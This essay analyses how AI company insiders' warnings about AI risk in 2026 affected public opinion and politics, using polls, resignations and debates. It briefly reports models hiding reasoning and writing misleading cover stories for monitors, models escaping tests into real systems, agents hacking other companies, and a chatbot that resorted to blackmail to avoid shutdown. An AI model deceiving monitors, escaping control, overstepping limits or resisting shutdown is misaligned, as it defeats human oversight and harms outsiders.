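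Critics objected at once, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Others suspected that the big companies wanted rules to protect them from smaller rivals.

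The usual reply to Sinofsky is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead to less careful competitors. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once and let outsiders verify that everyone was slowing down. Such rules are also the best available answer to Catalini, since a deal with China would need the same kind of checks. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

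Competitive pressure explains why a company would not stop for years, but OpenAI's two-week pause that summer showed that a company can act alone. Sinofsky's objection is also much stronger against Amodei, who runs a company, than against an engineer whose only options are to complain or quit.

The letter does not specify whom a slowdown would bind, so nobody can tell yet whether it would favour the largest companies over smaller rivals. Schulman's signature counts a little against the suspicion that it would, because his company is one of the challengers that such rules might hold back.

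Employees are not dissenting when they sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so their employees took little risk by signing, and some may have felt more pressure to sign than to refuse. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg said on the day his chief scientist signed that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". By signing, Zhao, Yue and their colleagues at Meta publicly disagreed with the head of their company, and their signatures are better evidence that employees can speak freely than several hundred signatures from Anthropic.

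### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" in their race to build self-improving superintelligence.

Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. Coxon thought that it could not withstand the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions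 alone. He told NPR in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that his fears came from seeing how fast AI was improving when nobody yet knew how to control it safely. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, most of them from OpenAI. Unlike in those earlier cases, Coxon's colleagues backed him while keeping their jobs. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

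Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, normally tries to write only about technical questions. But he wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from giving up the work. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that could nudge it towards better behaviour.

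Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and it is not extreme for the wider field. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. NPR found that many AI researchers, but not all, shared Coxon's concerns or a version of them.

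Hubinger and Marks evidently kept their jobs after saying that their employer's technology might kill everyone. Axios still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. But Anthropic's leaders had been warning of catastrophe for years, so the two were not defying them. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

They also did not repeat Coxon's accusation. Coxon wrote that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger agreed about the danger but wrote that the company was trying its best. Hubinger may simply believe this, but he may also have found it easier to agree publicly about the danger than to blame his employer for it.

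### Doubts about unreleased models

Employees made harsher criticisms when they could stay anonymous. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models, which had been very hard to contain or control in tests. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

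Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. One researcher said that if companies made AI systems smarter than people, the systems "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safety measures would then stop working.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to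 improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and the report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists inside both companies. It is much less reliable as a guide to how many employees share these doubts, because the sources are a small fraction of two large workforces and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. The report also shows that confidentiality agreements do not stop all leaks, although they probably help explain why the sources would not give their names.

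### Before and after leaving

Current employees who speak under their own names mostly talk about the danger of AI in general, or about pressures on the whole industry. Former employees and people who speak anonymously are more likely to blame a particular company. Kokotajlo and Coxon fit this pattern, as did Leike when he criticized OpenAI's safety culture on leaving. Exceptions include Joshua Achiam, who objected to OpenAI's subpoenas although he feared for his career.

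This difference does not prove that companies silence people, because those who leave are often the ones who disagree most. Following one person over time is more informative. Paul Christiano seems to have kept his objections to OpenAI's strategy private while he worked there, Ngo published his harshest judgements after leaving, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Coxon's case is harder to interpret because his fears came partly from recent progress he had seen, and he may have spoken out soon after he changed his mind.

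Employees therefore seem freer to warn about AI than to criticise their employers. An Anthropic employee can publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, but outsiders will learn much less from staff about whether the company tested its latest model properly, because those facts are confidential. This may distort public debate even if the public hears plenty about extinction, since people need to know how a company behaves to decide whether to trust it with that risk.

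No published survey appears to compare what company researchers and equally expert outsiders believe about AI risk, or what company researchers say in public and in private. AIWI has begun an anonymous survey of employees at six companies about how they raise concerns. It plans to publish a report but not to compare the companies. To measure how much the public is missing, a survey could ask company staff, former staff and academics the same questions about catastrophe, and ask the company staff whether they would give the same answers under their own names.

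## What effect insiders' warnings had on the public

By the autumn of 2026, people from inside the frontier companies had been warning the public about AI for more than three years. Commentators often fail to distinguish four effects the warnings might have had: people might notice a warning, believe it, want the government to act on it, or get the government to act. Each can happen without the next, so each needs its own measure. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September got far more attention than earlier departures, but polls don't show a matching change in what people believe.

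### Attention

Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained about "shiny products", got 6.1 million views on X. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and the warning got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the count above 115 million the day after Coxon posted. The Axios count is about 19 times Leike's total and more than 100 times Sharma's two-day count.

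X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user has seen it before or scrolls past it. Lichtenberg at one point treats the views as "over 100 million accounts", but fewer people than that must have seen the post, and fewer still must have read all of it. The comparison still holds, because X inflates all three counts in the same way.

The story also spread well beyond X. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon. A week after the resignation, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk had surged, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had increased it further. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which wants more public attention to AI risk, but the view counts support their account.

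### Belief

It is harder to tell whether this attention changed anyone's mind, because people's answers to polls about extinction vary widely depending on how the question is asked.

Yahoo News and YouGov put the question to 1,770 American adults in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In *NEW POLL*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Public First ran its online poll for Politico within a week of Coxon's post, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of that month.

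| Poll | Date | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
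| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

The two polls from before September differ by 26 points, but one sampled adults and the other registered voters, and they used different questions, so the gap is not evidence that fear fell during the winter. For the same reason, the difference between 27 per cent in June and 73 per cent in September doesn't measure the effect of Coxon's post. Also, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still tell Quinnipiac they are somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival.

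The way pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and left out every poll that used a panel anyone can join. Such panels can give badly wrong results. In one, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew Research Center got 3 per cent when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov uses volunteers, so its 53 per cent deserves more caution than Quinnipiac's figures, which came from calls to random telephone numbers.

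Changes in opinion are easier to detect when one pollster repeats the same question. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent said more harm, which Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as a rise of 11 points since April 2025. In September, weeks after the most widely seen warning, the figure was 53 per cent, a fall well within the error of polls like these. So opinion became much more negative before that warning and hardly changed between March and September.

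That series is about daily life, and a person could come to fear extinction while still finding chatbots useful. It does suggest that the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, mostly because many were already against it. Gallup (2026) found in May that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults in that survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. In Pew's June survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

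Two other polls point towards growing worry in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, used a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October. A larger share than before shared the insiders' concern that AI was moving too fast. But the issues that had not prompted Coxon's resignation, the environment and schools, saw the sharpest rises in worry.

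Insiders had mostly warned about AI agents acting on their own, but even people who accept that AI is dangerous may be thinking of a different danger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

### What people want done

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the same proportion for protecting American workers. Slightly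 fewer than half thought it that important to compete with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

Quinnipiac found even broader agreement on rules, with 86 per cent saying that companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

Support for a complete stop depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development but not an end to it. Slowing down is much closer to what Amodei,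 Altman and Hassabis asked for in September than to what MIRI wants, but the public may not have got the idea from them, since people often pick the moderate answer when a poll provides one.

People can also tell a pollster that companies should meet safety standards without giving anything up. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27 per cent who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two. Some may have meant extinction centuries from now, or thought that nothing could prevent it. Others may have agreed with a statement they had never thought much about.

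That poll took place before the summer's security incidents and Coxon's resignation, so the issue may matter more to voters now. Pollsters could find out by asking the same question again. The answer would be more useful to politicians than another poll showing majority support for "guardrails", which 91 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents already consider important.

### Reactions in Washington and London

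Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found that none of four earlier warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, drew such an immediate response from both parties.

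On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, as saying "we need to pump the brakes". He wanted mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing system. Trump, whose administration would have to carry out any such law, still opposed slowing down.

More formal steps followed that autumn. By the end of September, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and by mid-October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. In November it judged that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. These events followed the warnings, but diplomacy and elections have many causes, and most voters were choosing between candidates on other issues.

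The timing also makes it hard to attribute all the reactions to Coxon. Transformer reported that Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, so he was listening to pessimists outside the companies months before an insider's resignation made news. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and the federal government restricted some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. These binding decisions came before September, when politicians mostly made statements and proposals.

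In the states, data centres had prompted much firmer action than the risk of extinction had. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both once welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

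The insiders' basic message had changed little. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, which is about as alarming as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent. Leike's post is a weaker comparison than Lichtenberg suggests, because its best-known line is about OpenAI's priorities, whereas Coxon wrote about people's lives. But Sharma's warning was also sweeping, and it reached a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. If similar messages got such different responses, the audience, the circumstances or luck probably explain most of the difference.

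Lichtenberg cites three pollsters who found that public opinion on data centres shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. The level of opposition depends on the question. In March, 65 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed any AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49 per cent opposed, but another 30 per cent were neutral. By September, Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls found opposition of 71 per cent or higher.

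People who oppose data centres mostly cite electricity costs, water use and noise rather than the risk of human extinction. But they may still be more willing to believe the worst about AI companies, and to share a post by someone who has just quit one in disgust.

Americans had also grown more worried about jobs. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Government Technology, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026). The share who feared for their own job rose from 21 to 30 per cent.

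Within about a week of each other that July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems, as PBS reported. Until then, people who heard warnings about losing control of AI had to imagine what that would look like. Now they could read about a real case, though one much less serious than extinction. Nationwide protests against data centres took place the same month, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered them alongside the escapes.

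Researchers still working at Anthropic also publicly supported Coxon, as Nolan reported. One of them, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Readers could therefore no longer assume they were hearing from one disgruntled employee.

An ideal study would have asked the same people about extinction just before and just after 8 September, and compared those who saw the post with those who didn't. Researchers would have had only four days to collect the later answers, because on 12 September the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown. After that, nobody could separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of the post by an employee who had quit. Public First's poll began on 13 September, after both events.

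### How repetition can make a claim seem likelier

Lichtenberg also considers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a fear expressed in public seems more plausible to those who hear it. Some of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. The belief can spread this way even if nobody finds new evidence.

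A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen among people who reason sensibly. Suppose people start with no view on whether AI is dangerous, and each privately sees one clue that is right two times out of three. Ann and Ben both see worrying clues and say that AI is dangerous. Cara sees a reassuring clue, but she can infer that Ann and Ben saw worrying ones. Taken together, the three clues still make the odds of danger two to one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after Cara agrees for the same reason, whatever their own clue shows, so their clues never become public. A thousand people may then agree based only on Ann's and Ben's clues, which together justify only 80 per cent confidence.

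Small accidents can start a cascade. If X's software happens to show one post to many people in its first hour, or a few famous accounts share it, that post may spread widely while a nearly identical one gets little attention. This would help explain why Coxon's post did so much better than Sharma's. Its 115 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right, because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one.

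Hubinger and Marks had both studied the problem for years, so they were not just copying Coxon. But all three had worked at the same company and would have known much of the same research and many of the same people. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three experts who had reached their views separately. This difficulty is common when counting expert opinions in AI safety, because people in the field have close ties.

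A cascade fits the attention the post received better than it fits the poll results. If belief had spread from person to person that September, more people should have become negative about AI, and Quinnipiac's question about daily life should probably have shown some of the change. Perhaps most people who shared the post were already worried.

### Who gets quoted, and who persuades

Insiders could shape public debate just by being the people journalists call. To measure this, researchers would need to count how often news stories about AI quote company leaders, current and former employees, independent scientists and campaigners. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

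Existing studies of AI coverage look at the arguments instead. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three recurring disputes: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The dispute over pace was therefore well established before the warnings of 2026, although the study can't show who started it.

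Anthis and colleagues also describe earlier studies of AI news. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for its use in healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of the two, and the case for developing AI faster. Either method could help test the companies' influence if researchers also recorded where each quoted speaker worked.

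No published experiment appears to have shown people the same warning from a chief executive, a departing employee and an independent scientist to see whom they believe. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, but they varied the subject of the headlines and not the speaker.

Surveys of trust are the nearest substitute. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

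People who distrust an AI company may discount everything its chief executive says, including warnings, or they may think the danger must be real if even he admits it. Critics who call the warnings marketing expect anyone who understands the companies' interests to discount them, while journalists who put an executive's warning in a headline seem to expect readers to treat it as an admission.

A departing employee might avoid the problem by having inside knowledge and nothing to promote. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes his sincerity easier to believe. But his post already had over 115 million views when Axios published the interview, so what he said there can't explain why the post spread.

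### Paid video creators

Some campaigners have stopped relying on insiders and journalists to reach the public and now pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes this as a change of strategy. For a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, governments and other elite institutions to take the danger from AI seriously.

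Transformer explains that the field had avoided publicity partly for fear of setting off a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. By 2026 the race was well under way, so publicity carried less risk.

Campaigners like the new approach because it reaches far more people. When the Inquirer reported on ControlAI, the 2025 and 2026 videos on the group's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video and social media projects since 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, trained about a dozen creators. At least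 60 per cent of what they posted during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe.

This route still depends partly on the companies. Jeffrey Ladish, who advised the fellows on how to talk to ordinary people, used to work on security at Anthropic, and the panel he joined recommended looking for stories in research papers, including the companies' own. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but after he found a detail deep in the paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", it reached 10 million views. Creators may be freer than employees to criticise a company, but they have an incentive to choose the most frightening version of a story.

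Creators can also reach people who would never read an AI researcher's posts. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has an audience that is about 70 per cent women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI's effect on work, which may suit the public's priorities better than a message about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction below job losses and harm to relationships among their worries about AI.

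View counts for these videos, like those for Coxon's post, measure attention, and none of the groups has published evidence that viewers changed their minds. Hank Green, who made the sponsored video for SciShow, said he took all the points of view seriously. He added that he was inclined to think "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

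## Whether the debate would have been better without these ties

Campaigners can now reach millions of people without the AI companies' help, but they do so after the leaders of those companies have already said that AI could end humanity. Judging whether the companies' ties to safety-concerned researchers helped or harmed public debate means comparing it with a debate without those ties, which nobody can observe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and the writer Scott Alexander argued about this in April 2026 and disagreed partly because they imagined different alternatives.

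### Alexander's case for the ties

Alexander was replying to Bensinger's complaint that worried people in and around the companies had played down their fears. He thought that if MIRI had got its way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and safety-minded researchers would have stayed out of AI companies. In that scenario, the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, all with Yann LeCun's attitude to safety, and their alignment teams would do little more than stop chatbots from saying bad words.

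In that world, Alexander wrote, no head of a leading AI company would be begging policymakers to wake up, as Amodei did in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Jan Leike would not have a large amount of computing power for alignment research at Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever would not have $50 billion for his own secretive alignment project.

In return, dangerous AI would have arrived a couple of years later, but Alexander thought the extra years would have been pointless. In his view, people need time between recognizing the danger and facing it, and slower AI development would also have delayed that recognition.

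How long people have to act depends on what alarms them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people become alarmed enough to act in 2027 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, which gives them three years. Now suppose AI development runs two years behind that schedule, so dangerous AI arrives in 2032. If alarm depends only on what AI can visibly do, it comes in 2029, and people still have three years. If it also depends on executives admitting the danger, and none do, alarm might not come until 2031, leaving one year. If outside researchers would have alarmed everyone by 2027 anyway, people have five years.

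Events partly support Alexander's view that people become alarmed about AI as it becomes more capable. ChatGPT alarmed many people, and American opinion had soured months before Jacob Coxon's warning. But the more alarm depends on what AI can do, the less the executives' warnings can have added to it. Researchers could also have made good use of extra years without any public alarm, by working on alignment theory that does not need powerful models.

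Parts of Alexander's list are doubtful too. Buck Shlegeris asked why Alexander thought Sutskever was working on alignment at all, and another commenter said that Sutskever's company had published nothing about how it would make progress on the problem. Alexander replied that he had no inside knowledge, but that Sutskever seemed sincerely frightened.

Alexander had made a similar argument years earlier, asking whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow down the ones that responded to criticism, letting companies that cared less take the lead. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a thirty-year delay might be worthwhile.

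### The charge that MIRI helped to start the race

Alexander also said that MIRI had helped start the race it now wants to stop. He blamed it for introducing DeepMind to its funders, getting Altman and Musk into AI, and building excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI did tell these people that AI would destroy the world, he wrote, but it should have realised that investors would focus more on how powerful AI would be. He therefore thought it unfair of MIRI's staff to attack others for choosing their words carefully.

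Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at promoting stories that help him. He doubted that MIRI had, on balance, brought advanced AI closer, and thought any such effect was small. He added that MIRI's fear of speeding up advanced AI had constrained everything he wrote there.

Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, so "myth" is too strong for the part about DeepMind, though the part about OpenAI has much weaker support. The introduction shows only that MIRI helped. To know how much this help sped up AI, a historian would have to work out whether DeepMind would have found another investor, and how much later.

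Both men have trouble applying their arguments consistently. If a couple of years make no difference, MIRI did little harm by starting the race early. Alexander's charge is stronger as a complaint about whom MIRI attracted, since he called them "a bunch of the worst people in the world". Bensinger thinks MIRI hardly changed the pace of AI, but that Anthropic may have shortened the time remaining by years. He can defend this distinction because Anthropic trains frontier models and MIRI does not, but he still has to say what other companies would have done in Anthropic's place. He wrote that he is usually wary of blaming people for speeding up the race, since somebody else might have done the same. He thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists because they had an unusual combination of traits and views.

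### The case that the ties delayed alarm

Some people think the ties did harm. Richard Ngo argues that safety-concerned people made the danger arrive sooner, sometimes using overhang arguments to justify doing so. Critics also claim that the presence of these people made AI companies seem to have the danger under control, so the public and governments took longer to react.

Bensinger accepted that Anthropic's leaders had said frightening things, but he asked what an uninformed person would take from their average statement, giving most weight to those Anthropic tries hardest to publicise. By that standard, he thought, the company mostly sounds like a normal business that takes its responsibilities seriously. Amodei gave his 25 per cent estimate when an interviewer asked for it on stage, and Anthropic has never put an urgent warning on its front page. Bensinger considered messages like "we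 have things covered" more dangerous than any ordinary risk to a company's reputation, because they make it harder for society to change course.

Bensinger also objected to what Amodei told lawmakers. Amodei had called long-term risks "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them indirectly, using more immediate risks as practice, even though he expected extremely powerful AI within years. Bensinger accused him of dismissing any agreement with China early and loudly, which could make such an agreement harder to reach.

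David Krueger, the Montreal professor, made a similar complaint in comments published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). He welcomed the chief executives' moves towards a coordinated slowdown, but said they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

Amodei's appeal that September answered part of the complaint. He asked for a slowdown and, as Grech notes in *Dario Is Right* (2026), an eventual global agreement that would include China. Two days later President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Plain speaking by the heads of the leading companies therefore did not persuade the politician with the most power to act on it. It might have worked better in 2023, when Altman was asking the Senate for licences and there was a different president.

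Bensinger thought effective altruism had about a 55 per cent chance of having reduced AI risk overall, and he did not conclude that the world would be better off if these people had never existed. He complained that the people in and around Anthropic could have been much franker. Alexander defended the ties by comparing them with a world in which worried people never joined the companies. Bensinger mostly compared them with a world in which the same people behaved better, so both could be right.

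Bensinger also thought that safety-concerned people tended to settle for companies only slightly better than their rivals. He recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, others replied that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because Hassabis could not be trusted. He saw the same reasoning in later support for Anthropic.

### How campaigners use executives' admissions

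Campaigners often quote company leaders, even when they wish the companies did not exist. In one online argument, a commenter told a campaigner that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had made the campaigner's job far easier. The campaigner regularly pointed out that chief executives acknowledged the risk. The commenter wrote that if Google Brain (an older Google research group), Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their leaders would have dismissed the danger as science fiction.

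Another reader replied that this was the wrong comparison. The campaigner thought company leaders were sincerely worried but sent mixed signals for strategic reasons, and wanted them to state their worry and its consequences plainly. The commenter answered that the campaigner had also publicly wished that the three companies did not exist, and that without them there would have been no such admissions to quote.

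Public arguments about AI risk show how useful the admissions are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accusing the companies of racing ahead "despite acknowledging the great risks". Without the acknowledgement, he would have had to establish the risks first. Musk made the point more directly on a podcast in September, after many people at Anthropic and OpenAI had called their own models dangerous. "I think we should believe them," he said, as Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

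A listener who can't judge a technical argument can still understand why it matters that a company's own chief executive accepts it. But this persuades only listeners who believe the executive. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, calls such warnings "distraction tactics" and thinks some large companies use them to win rules that keep out smaller competitors. Legum was also sceptical because he thought Amodei's proposals were fairly weak and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

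Campaigners had other sources of credibility. Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio would probably have signed it whoever ran the AI companies. The warning did not depend on the executives' signatures, though they made it harder to dismiss.

### Meta and xAI

If Alexander is right, companies with weaker ties to safety-concerned researchers should say less about catastrophe and do less to prevent it. Meta and xAI are the best available tests of this prediction.

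Meta's leaders have mostly played down the danger. In a July 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute judged that Zuckerberg and LeCun offered the strongest counter-argument from any major company to fears of extinction. LeCun had called such fears "complete B.S." Zuckerberg had described AI deception as a longer-term, theoretical risk, though he thought it made sense to worry about bioweapons.

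In September 2026 Zuckerberg rejected the other companies' call for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that companies already have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models, because people will not use AI agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He repeated the argument later that month (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*). The argument works best for faults that customers notice. An agent that harms outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked other companies, may still please its user.

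Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. If Meta does this, it is avoiding the research that Bensinger accuses Anthropic of pursuing. If companies like Meta had led the field, people might have been less worried about AI, and the most dangerous kind might have taken longer to build.

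Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has warned of catastrophe for longer than almost any other executive. In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 per cent, and in 2026 he told jurors in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these companies' safety work. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

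| Company | What its leaders say about extreme risk | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frequent, unprompted warnings | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | Occasional warnings | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Frequent warnings from DeepMind's leaders, but not from Google's | C (2.01) | C | D | C− |
| Meta | Little until 2025, somewhat more since | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
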